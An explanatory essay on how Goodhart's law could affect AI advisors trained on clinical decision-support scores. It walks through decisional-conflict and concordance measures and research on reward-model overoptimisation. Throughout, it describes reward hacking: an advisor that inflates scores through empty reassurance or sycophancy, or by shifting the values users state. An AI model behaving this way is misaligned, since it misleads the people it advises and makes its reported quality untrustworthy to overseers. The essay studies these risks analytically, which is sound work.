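# Goodhart's law and AI advisors trained on decision-support scores

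## Which scores judge decision support, and how could AI training use them?

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target. The law matters for decision aids, which are tools that help people with difficult personal choices. Good decisions are hard to observe, so the researchers who build these aids judge them by proxies called decision-support scores. These scores measure whether the choice fits the person's stated values, how uncertain the person feels, what they know, and how satisfied or regretful they are afterwards. Most of the work on them comes from medicine.

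People now also take such choices to AI advisors, which are conversational AI systems that developers train by rewarding some replies over others. If developers used a decision-support score as the reward, an advisor might get better at helping people decide, or it might only get better at raising the score.

### One decision, and an aid for it

A man with cancer confined to his prostate can have the gland removed or have radiotherapy, and his chance of survival is nearly the same with either. In ProtecT, a British trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring. *Fifteen-year outcomes after monitoring, surgery, or radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, the trial's 2023 report, found that 2.2% of men died from the disease after surgery and 2.9% after radiotherapy, with no statistically significant difference among the three groups.

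The side effects of surgery and radiotherapy do differ. Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, who followed the same men from year 7 to year 12, found that 18 to 24% of the surgery group leaked enough urine to need pads, against 3 to 8% of the radiotherapy group. At seven years, 18% of the surgery group had erections sufficient for intercourse, against 27% of the radiotherapy group, though that gap closed by year 12. Other problems were more common after radiotherapy. By year 12, 12% of that group had fecal leakage, against 6% of the surgery group, and 48% got up at least twice a night to urinate, against 34%. Men can sensibly choose different treatments depending on which side effects they most want to avoid. Researchers call such decisions preference-sensitive.

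At a minimum, a decision aid makes the decision explicit, gives evidence on the options and their benefits and harms, and helps the person clarify what they value, according to *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype with these parts. The 282 participants, who all had or had had a cancer other than lung cancer, imagined being diagnosed with early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy, with about equal chances of survival. Everyone read about expected outcomes, procedures and complications.

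Two of the three groups then did a values clarification exercise. One group ranked six features of treatment by importance. The other compared 12 pairs of unlabelled treatment profiles, for example one with severe side effects and high certainty of success against one with almost no side effects and low certainty. The software chose each pair based on the person's earlier answers. At the end, it displayed the features that had mattered most to that person, but not which treatment their answers favoured.

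*Establishing the Effectiveness* (Sepucha, Thomson and colleagues, 2012), a chapter of the international standards for decision aids, gives several reasons not to judge an aid by whether patients end up healthier. The aids are for decisions with more than one reasonable option, so there is usually no clearly superior treatment. Patients also differ in how much length of life they would trade for quality of life. Finally, a decision should be judged by the odds rather than by how it turned out. A man who weighs the risks carefully, has the operation and suffers a rare complication has not decided badly. The field therefore needs scores other than health outcomes.

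### How researchers compute the scores

*Concordance.* Values-choice concordance, also called values congruence, is the degree to which the chosen option fits the values the person stated. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, describe the usual procedure: elicit the person's goals or preferences, identify the option they chose, and calculate how well the two match. For a group of *n* people one can write it as

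$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}(v_i) = a_i\right]$$

where $v_i$ stands for person *i*'s stated values, $\hat{a}(v_i)$ for the option those values predict, $a_i$ for the option the person took, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A concordance score depends on the rule used to predict each patient's treatment. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring decision quality*, surveyed 440 women who had undergone surgery for early breast cancer, for which mastectomy (removing the breast) and removing only the lump followed by radiation give equivalent survival. The women rated eight goals and concerns, such as avoiding radiation, from 0 to 10. A regression model used those ratings and the stage of disease to estimate each woman's probability of having had a mastectomy. A woman counted as concordant if her estimate was 0.5 or more and she had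 had a mastectomy, or if it was below 0.5 and she had not. By this rule, 89% were concordant. The researchers fitted the model to the same women's choices, so the figure partly measures how well the model fits. They interpret it only for groups. They had expected concordant women to report more confidence and less regret than the others, but the two groups reported similar levels of both.

Other teams use simpler rules. Yılmaz and colleagues assessed each participant separately. In the ranking group, they used the feature a participant ranked first to identify which of the two treatments fit, or the feature ranked second if the first was survival. A 2026 trial in hip and knee arthritis, *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, compared the treatment patients said they preferred with the one they received, and counted anyone unsure as a mismatch.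 All these rules take the stated values as given, which is a weakness if the advisor can influence them.

*Decisional conflict* is felt uncertainty about a choice, and its standard measure is the Decisional Conflict Scale. *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) sets out the scale's 16 statements, which fall into five subscales.

| Subscale | Items | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | "I know the benefits of each option." |
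| Values clarity | 3 | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me." |
| Support | 3 | "I am choosing without pressure from others." |
| Uncertainty | 3 | "I feel sure about what to choose." |
| Effective decision | 4 | "I expect to stick with my decision." |

The respondent answers each statement on a scale from "strongly agree" (0) to "strongly disagree" (4). The total is the average answer multiplied by 25:

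$$\text{DCS} = 25 \times \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j$$

so it runs from 0, no conflict, to 100, extreme conflict. Someone who answers "agree" throughout scores exactly 25, which is also the usual lower cut-off. O'Connor associates scores below 25 with people carrying out their decisions, and scores above 37.5 with delay or with feeling unsure about going ahead. As Pozzar, Berry and Hong (2019), in *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*, explain, only people who have already decided answer the "effective decision" items. The same authors note how common the scale is: 63 of the 105 trials in the 2017 edition of the Cochrane review used it.

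The score is popular not only because it is convenient but also because high conflict often goes with real problems. The manual cites a study by Sun in which, for each unit increase in the score, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 5 times more likely to express regret and 3 times more likely to fail a knowledge test on the options. But every item measures how informed, clear or supported a person feels, so reassurance might lower the score as readily as information does.

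Knowledge scores are the percentage of factual questions that patients answer correctly. The hip and knee trial, for instance, asked how many in 100 people have less hip pain after a hip replacement, with 30, 50, 70 and 90 as possible answers, and classed patients who scored above 60% as well informed. In the breast surgery survey, Sepucha and colleagues marked "I am not sure" as wrong and gave a skipped question the credit a random guess would earn on average. The tests are not very standardised. In their 2013 review, Sepucha and colleagues found that researchers had written 36 of 59 knowledge tests specifically for the trial they were running. The field defines "decision quality" as knowledge and concordance together, so a patient must be informed and also receive the treatment that fits.

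*Satisfaction and regret.* Satisfaction means being content with the decision or with how it was reached. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, a 2026 meta-analysis of trials in cancer patients, gives the Satisfaction with Decision scale as a typical measure. Measures of satisfaction and decisional conflict overlap. The last of the 16 items on O'Connor's Decisional Conflict Scale is "I am satisfied with my decision", and the Satisfaction with Decision scale has items on feeling informed and clear about one's values.

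Researchers measure regret later, once people have begun to live with the results of their choice. The Decision Regret Scale has five items on distress or remorse about the choice, and researchers usually report it from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more regret. The breast surgery survey measured regret with one question, whether the woman would have the same type of surgery again. Luck in how the choice turned out affects these answers, and some researchers would rather take all their measurements before and just after a person uses the aid.

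### The case for the scores

The 2024 Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or no intervention.

The pooled risk ratio for concordance was 1.75 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13; 21 trials). If 40 in 100 patients under usual care made an informed choice that fitted their values, that ratio implies 70 in 100 would do so with an aid. Knowledge rose by 11.9 points out of 100, across 107 trials. On the conflict scale, scores for feeling uninformed fell by 10.0 points and scores for being unclear about personal values fell by 7.9. Patients with an aid were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. Regret did not change, with a difference of 1.2 points in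 the aids' favour and an interval that includes zero, across 22 trials. The reviewers rate the evidence on concordance as moderate certainty and the evidence on the other results as high certainty.

The effect can be larger for the prostate decision. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer*, a 2026 report on an aid in routine German care, cites a randomized trial in which the average conflict score fell from 53 to 31 among men who used an aid and rose from 49 to 52 in the control group. The average for men who used an aid therefore went from well above the 37.5 cut-off to below it.

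This good record is why a developer might use these scores. People who used the aids felt better informed and also knew more, which is what one hopes for from a proxy. However, in 161 of the trials the reviewers could not tell whether participants or staff knew who had received the aid, and knowing this can affect how informed people feel more easily than how they answer factual questions. More importantly for AI training, the makers of these aids wrote them to inform people and then measured the scores. Nobody ran a process that rewrote an aid thousands of times to find whatever wording improved the scores.

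### From score to reward

AI developers have such a process, called preference-based training. It adjusts a model so that its replies get higher scores from people, or from a model that predicts people's ratings. It works in three steps.

1. The model writes several replies to the same message.
2. People rate the replies or pick the better of two. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict them.
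3. An algorithm adjusts the first model so that replies with a high predicted rating become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

In a common version the reward model gives each reply a number *r*, and developers fit those numbers to the raters' choices through

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that a wider gap between $r_A$ and $r_B$ means a more confident prediction that people will prefer A. The update in step 3 depends on *r* alone. Why the raters liked a reply, and whether they were right to, does not enter into it except through that number.

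A decision-support score would enter at step 2. Suppose the man with prostate cancer discusses his options with an AI advisor. Afterwards he could fill in the Decisional Conflict Scale, and the developer could set the reward at 100 minus his score. Or he could rank the side effects by how much they matter to him, and the advisor would get a reward of 1 if he then chose the treatment his ranking predicts. The developer could turn a knowledge test or a satisfaction rating into a reward just as easily. Each decision yields only one score, perhaps weeks after the conversation, so a developer would probably train a reward model to predict the score from the transcript. The prediction would then be a proxy for a score that is itself a proxy.

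Goodhart's law is a concern here because an advisor can earn the same reward in more than one way. A clear account of leakage rates might lower the man's conflict score, but so might telling him that he has obviously thought this through and can't go wrong. If reassurance works as well and takes less effort, training can favour it. One familiar result is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

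### Practice in 2026

Researchers already evaluate AI decision aids on these outcomes or similar ones. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* reports a randomized trial of an aid that gives patients personal predictions about knee replacement. The trial measured decision quality, conflict, regret and satisfaction. Aids built on language models are at an earlier stage.

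*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for choosing treatments for a chronic joint disease that begins before the age of 16. The patient fills in a questionnaire about preferences. OpenAI's o3 model then combines the answers with the medical record and a curated library of guidelines and studies, and writes up to two treatment plans for the patient to discuss with the doctor. Three rheumatologists rated the tool's output on ten real cases, with patient preferences generated by another model. They judged the output acceptable in 97% of ratings for safety and 97% for acknowledging what the patient wanted, but in 70% for appropriateness of treatment and 60% for factual consistency.

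Separately, 34 patients aged 12 and over saw a short demonstration of the tool, discussed it, and completed standard questionnaires on acceptability and preparation for decision making. They expected the tool to prepare them for appointments and give them the confidence to speak up. 67% thought it would make choosing a medicine easier, but when asked whether it would help them choose one, 52% answered "maybe".

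These patients rated a demonstration and the doctors rated specific advice, so the two sets of scores do not measure the same thing. In three of the five cases with low marks, the aid recommended methotrexate to a patient who had already taken it, and attributed to that drug alone an improvement that the rheumatologists attributed to a combination of drugs. Few teenagers could catch these errors, and a questionnaire about feeling prepared would not detect them. The 60% figure is also uncertain, because the three doctors agreed with one another on factual consistency in only a third of cases.

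A second example is the GPT-4 chatbot tested in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues, 2026), which explains and arranges genetic testing for hereditary cancer. In a pilot trial with 28 cancer survivors, the chatbot group averaged 33 on decisional conflict after six months, compared with 53 in the comparison group. Average regret scores were 17.5 in the chatbot group and 37 in the comparison group. Average knowledge scores were nearly the same, at 4.0 and 3.9 out of 10.

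The trial shows that decisional conflict and knowledge did not move together in a real, if very small, system. It does not show that the chatbot soothed people without teaching them anything, because the comparison group had received only a letter, and 11 of the 15 people in the chatbot group had gone on to be tested, with negative or inconclusive results that the researchers describe as generally reassuring. Users' reactions also changed how hard the chatbot pushes, because the team revised it by hand after user testing. It once asked users whether they wanted testing. It now tells them that testing is "highly recommended" and offers more encouragement, as well as an option to take more time before deciding. National guidelines do recommend testing for these patients, so the firmer wording may well be right.

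No published system appears to use concordance, decisional conflict, regret or a patient's knowledge score as its training reward. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, an overview from October 2026, finds that the evidence on AI in shared decisions supports only "cautious interest". Barbaric and colleagues suggest retraining their aid in a loop with a language model as judge, but the aim would be to match clinicians' reasoning. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that learns through rewards when to order another test and when to commit to a diagnosis, which is right or wrong in a way that the choice between surgery and radiotherapy is not.

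The nearest existing practice is training on user satisfaction ratings. Developers of general-purpose chatbots collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes or side-by-side comparisons from users, and can use them in the three steps above. A thumbs-up is a cruder signal than anything on the clinical scales because the user gives it to a single reply, within seconds, and often before deciding anything. For now, any claim about an advisor trained on the clinical scores is an inference from trials that used the scales but did not train on them, and from separate experiments that trained on ratings instead.

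## Why would rewarding a score make it a worse guide to good advice?

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, warned that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". If a central bank tries to steer the economy by limiting one kind of financial asset, for example, banks can devise new kinds that the limit does not cover. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made much the same point about schools in 1976. He argued that test scores are a fair guide to achievement under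 ordinary teaching, but lose that value once they become the goal.

Strathern's sentence describes an outcome but not how it comes about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which often occur together. Each has a counterpart in decision support.

### Four routes from a good score to a bad one

*Regressional Goodhart* is selection for measurement error. Any score is the quality one cares about plus some error, so whoever picks the highest scorer gets some of each. Suppose two versions of a decision aid help patients equally, but the patients who tried one of them happened to fill in the Decisional Conflict Scale on a better day. A developer who keeps the version with the lower conflict score has selected for the better day. If quality $G$ and error $E$ are independent and both follow a bell curve, each extra point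 of score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

points of quality. With equal variances, a ten-point improvement in the score is worth five points of quality. The score exaggerates the gain, but a higher score is still better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selecting for extreme scores leads to cases where the earlier correlation between the score and the goal fails. The evidence that low decisional conflict goes with better decisions comes from patients with ordinary scores, such as the men in the prostate trial whose average fell to 31. A man who scores 0 strongly agrees that he is informed, clear and sure about choosing between surgery and radiotherapy. He may have thought the choice through unusually well, or he may not have taken in the side effects at all.

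*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone changes a score without changing what causes it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything. An advisor could similarly raise scores on a knowledge test by having patients memorise the answers. A patient who has memorised the answer to the hip and knee trial's question on pain relief will get the mark whether or not they understand what the operation involves.

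*Adversarial Goodhart* involves a second party with its own goals. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A clinic that earned a bonus for low conflict scores could give the questionnaire only to patients who had already decided.

### An advisor with ten units of effort

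An example with invented numbers shows how a score can look valid and still fail as a reward. An advisor has ten units of effort to spend on each patient. Each unit spent informing the patient adds 1 to the quality of the decision and 1 to the score. Each unit spent reassuring the patient adds 2 to the score and nothing to quality.

Before anyone optimises for the score, it looks like an excellent guide to quality. Suppose researchers compare advisors that all split their effort evenly between informing and reassuring. Some put in four units of effort per patient and get a score of 6 and a quality of 2, while others put in eight and get 12 and 4. Score and quality are perfectly correlated, so researchers running a validation study would recommend the score.

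If training pushes the score as high as possible, the advisor ends up only reassuring, because each unit moved from informing to reassuring adds a point to the score and takes a point off quality. That advisor has a score of 20 and a quality of 0, while one that only informs has 10 for both, so anyone choosing between them by score would pick the worse advisor.

The result changes if reassurance has diminishing returns, which seems realistic, since a patient who has heard three times that either choice is fine gains little from hearing it again. If the first unit of reassurance adds 2 points to the score, the next 1.6, then 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and nothing after that, the advisor gives only three units, because a fourth would add less than the 1 point the advisor would get from informing the patient instead.

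| Advisor | Informing | Reassuring | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, informs only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 units, maximises score, constant returns | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 units, maximises score, diminishing returns | 7 | 3 | 11.8 | 7 |
| 20 units, maximises score, diminishing returns | 17 | 3 | 21.8 | 17 |

If reassurance has diminishing returns, the advisor still wastes some effort on it, but a more capable advisor puts all its extra effort into informing. If the returns are constant, an advisor with 20 units of effort would score 40 and still have a quality of 0. The damage therefore depends on how much the next unit of reassurance would add to the score compared with the next unit of information. Informing can have diminishing returns too, because people tire of facts, and that would push the advisor back towards reassurance.

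The example also assumes, generously, that reassurance is harmless. If it led patients to skip the page on side effects, quality would fall below what they would have managed alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

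### Why nobody has to intend it

Some of the advisor's replies in the example will happen to contain a little more reassurance than others. If those replies get higher scores, training makes similar replies more likely, so the next batch contains more reassurance to choose from. This can happen without the advisor wanting to deceive anyone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2026 paper, models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The biases include a preference for long answers and for sycophancy. In this model, reward hacking, meaning a high reward without the intended result, is the growth of the average bias during training.

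*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real case in which an automatic optimiser repeatedly revised an AI agent to raise its score from a language model acting as judge. The judge was sensitive to certain keywords. Nothing in the record of earlier revisions pointed to that weakness, but the optimiser found it because repeating the right words was an easier way to score well than being precise.

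Training on a score can make even a very rare kind of reply the most common one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies to a prompt. Two are common, at 49% each, and have true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. Before training, the reward looks informative because the better of the two common replies also earns more. Training then multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward and a smaller $\lambda$ means harder optimisation. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the model gives the worst reply more and more often, until it almost never gives the other two.

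### Why training presses harder than a trial

The scales described earlier have worked reasonably well in trials, but that doesn't mean they will work equally well as rewards. A trial only produces a score, and developers usually do no more with it than keep the better of two versions. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the size of a Goodhart effect depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised, and training optimises it far more strongly than choosing between two versions does.

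One can put rough numbers on the difference. A common measure of how far optimisation has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if every reply is as likely as before, and it grows as the process favours replies that used to be rare. The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence is

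$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the model's original outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to the best of 60,000, which gives about 10 nats. Choosing between two aids after a trial is not the same as best-of-two sampling, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training on rewards, also builds each change on the last. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran 6,000 training steps in each of four rounds.

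### What happened as the pressure rose

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how the real quality of a model's replies changes as the model gets better at scoring well on a reward model. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised replies against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

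The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimised replies no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That threshold is specific to their set-up, but it suggests that clinical scales may provide too little training data, since the breast surgery survey had 440 women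 and each decision yields one score.

The experiment also leaves out the problem that matters most for decision support, the gap between ratings and what people actually want. It measures only the gap between a reward model and the ratings it predicts, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. A reward model could predict a patient's conflict score perfectly and still reward empty reassurance.

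Later work has found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. Wolf and colleagues tested a common fix, collecting fresh ratings on the model's latest replies and retraining the reward model. It helped, especially when they also kept all the earlier ratings. For most methods, though, rounds after the third added less, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

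Of these results, the closest to health advice is from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studied models trained with rubrics, checklists that a language model uses to grade each reply. In the medical experiment, the proxy score and a separate gold score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, rose together until about step 240. The gold score then fell from a peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The loss was small, but someone tracking only the proxy score would have seen steady improvement. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points.

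It is less clear whether more capable models make the problem worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects mixed findings. In some simulated tasks, more capable agents earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. Gao and colleagues saw little difference between the two sizes of model they trained. In direct preference training, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. None of Gao's models could have gamed the reward deliberately, and the team warned that its curves might not hold for models that can.

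The amount of feedback matters in a more predictable way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation brings no gain and risks a loss. More data helps, but slowly: by this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. They have yet to test the law with human raters, or by training a model instead of selecting and reweighting its replies.

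### When a flawed score still helps

All these curves rise before they fall, so optimising an imperfect score can do good if it stops in time. The fall is also not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised thousands of imperfect rewards in small simulated worlds and saw the true reward rise and then drop in 19.3% of experiments, an effect they call "common (albeit not universal)". In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, limited optimisation of a proxy that carries very little information about the true goal can still be better than no optimisation. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Their main concern is that a highly capable system that pursues such a proxy without limit does far worse than one that acts at random.

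Rubric training has also had practical successes. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three models on rubrics generated in several ways and found that every method improved all three models on two separate benchmarks. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports gains from rubric training that carried over to HealthBench-Hard, the same benchmark on which the *Rubric Dropout* model scored lower. But these benchmarks score only the replies, so they cannot show whether anyone made a better decision.

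Several theorems describe when to expect success. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes until the optimised cars learn to block the on-ramps, which lets the motorway flow freely and strands everyone else. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

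$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where the two $\Delta$s are gains over the starting model in standard deviations, $r$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under that starting model, and $\chi^2$ measures how far behaviour has moved from it. If $r$ is 0.8, the proxy gain has to exceed 0.6 times the square root of $\chi^2$ to guarantee a real improvement. If $r$ is 0.3, the factor is 0.95. A weaker proxy therefore supports less movement. In their language-model experiment, with a larger reward model again standing in for the truth, the true reward was 16.37 before training. It fell to 9.16 when they optimised the proxy without restraint, and rose to 16.94 when they kept the model close to its starting point.

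The effect of optimising a score also depends on how often the score is wrong by a large amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are less rare. With heavy tails, a model can reach an enormous reward while being no more useful than before, even when it is penalised for moving away from its original behaviour. With light tails, more optimisation keeps helping, as long as the errors are independent of quality. The clinical scales look fairly safe in this respect. Decisional conflict can't fall below 0 and one person's concordance is either 0 or 1, so no single reply can earn an enormous reward.

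Independence is the weak point, and Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt that it holds in practice. Effort an advisor spends on reassuring is effort it does not spend on informing, so the error in the score grows as quality falls. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption for the case where quality and error both follow a bell curve. With $c$ for their covariance, each extra point of score brings

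$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(E)+2c}$$

points of quality at high scores. If quality varies more than the error does, this is always positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi call that case benign, because quality keeps rising even though the score becomes a poor way to tell one top performer from another.

The ten-unit advisor with constant returns fails this condition. Each unit of reassurance adds two points of error, so among advisors that use all ten units, the error varies twice as much as quality and in the opposite direction. The formula then gives −1, which means quality falls by one point for each point the score rises. But reassurance doesn't have to displace information. If it calms a frightened patient enough that they can take in the side effects, $c$ could be positive, and quality would then keep rising with the score.

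## Could an advisor raise concordance by changing what users say they value?

A concordance score compares the values a person states with the option they choose, and it rises when the two match, regardless of which one changed. An advisor can therefore raise the score by helping someone find the option that fits their values, or by leading them to state values that fit the option they were already going to choose.

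Suppose someone has two job offers and cares about only two things, pay and free time. They give pay a weight of 0.4 and free time a weight of 0.6. On a ten-point scale, they rate job A at 9 for pay and 3 for free time, and job B at 5 for pay and 8 for free time. Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding up gives

$$A = 0.4 \times 9 + 0.6 \times 3 = 5.4 \qquad B = 0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 8 = 6.8$$

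so B fits better. The person then talks to an AI advisor. The conversation dwells on rent and savings, and by the end they put the weight on pay at 0.7. Now A wins by 7.2 to 5.9, though nothing about either job has changed. With $w$ for the weight on pay, the two jobs tie when

$$9w + 3(1-w) = 5w + 8(1-w)$$

which gives $w = 5/9$, or about 0.56. If the person takes job A, the choice is concordant with the weights they gave after the conversation and discordant with the ones they gave before it.

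The ratings of the jobs can change as well as the weights, and small changes add up. If the weight on pay rises only to 0.5, B still wins by 6.5 to 6.0. But if the person also decides that A's hours are not so bad and raises its free-time rating from 3 to 4.1, A scores slightly higher than B.

A larger example, again with invented numbers, shows which advisor a reward would favour. In it, 100 people all start with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Sixty lean towards B and 40 towards A, perhaps because they saw its salary first. Without an advisor, everyone follows their leaning. One advisor explains the trade-off, and 20 of the 40 switch to B. Another praises whichever option the user already leans towards, and 30 of the 40 raise their weight on pay above 0.56 and choose A.

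| Advisor | People taking job B | Concordance with later weights | Concordance with first weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Explains the trade-off | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Talks up the user's leaning | 60 | 90% | 60% |

A developer who collects the weights after the conversation would reward the third advisor most, even though it changed nobody's choice. Collecting them beforehand would expose the difference, but it would also penalise an advisor that reminded someone of a forgotten debt. Whether a change in weights is help or manipulation depends on how it came about.

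The result in the table depends on my assumption that weights are easier to move than choices.

 Research on how people make hard choices gives some reason to believe it.

### How people do this without an advisor

Coherence shifting occurs when a person's weights and appraisals drift, before they choose, towards the option they already lean to. *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* (Carpenter, Yates and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with job offers from two department stores. Splendor offers a private office and a short commute, while Bonnie's Best pays $1,400 a year more and gives more holiday. Someone who leans slightly towards Splendor might start by giving it a total score of +2. If each weight, and each appraisal of the Splendor offer, then moves one point in its favour, the total rises to +18. The person now cares a little more about the office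 and a little less about the salary, and finds the short holiday more bearable.

Other psychologists have explained this drift as a way to save effort or reach a consistent view. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that it also relieves discomfort, and ran three studies to test this.

In Study 1, they randomly assigned people recruited online to one of five versions of the job choice, and analysed 247 responses. In the mildest version, people chose between a commute 4 minutes shorter and $400 more in pay. In the harshest, they chose between a commute 38 minutes shorter and $3,000 more. Before choosing, people rated how anxious, stressed and conflicted they felt, and how unpleasant the decision was. Harder trade-offs felt worse, but the version explained only about 3% of the variation in these ratings. The researchers attributed the small effect to the fact that no real jobs were at stake.

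In Study 2, 58 students made the same kind of choice while electrodes on one palm measured their arousal. They rated the jobs' features and the importance of each feature at the start, again after hearing that one offer might fall through, and a third time after choosing. Arousal fell more over the three rounds in students whose ratings shifted more, and these students also called the decision less difficult afterwards (r = −0.34). Arousal stayed about the same in students whose ratings shifted little.

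The timing fits the theory less well, because the relief is supposed to come before the choice. In the second round, before anyone had made a final choice, students who shifted more were somewhat more aroused than the others (r = 0.26). They were calmer only after choosing (r = −0.27). The study is also correlational, so some students may have shifted more because they found the decision easy.

Study 3 was another experiment, with 106 students in the analysis. One group first struggled with anagrams after the researchers told them that most people find them easy. The frustration was meant to use up their capacity to manage their emotions. A second group did anagrams described as difficult, and a third did none. If coherence shifting is a way of managing emotions, the frustrated group should shift less. It shifted less in its ratings of how desirable the jobs' features were, averaging −0.35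 on the researchers' index, against 0.17 and 0.16 in the other groups. This is only modest support for the theory, because the importance weights showed no reliable effect and the combined index narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

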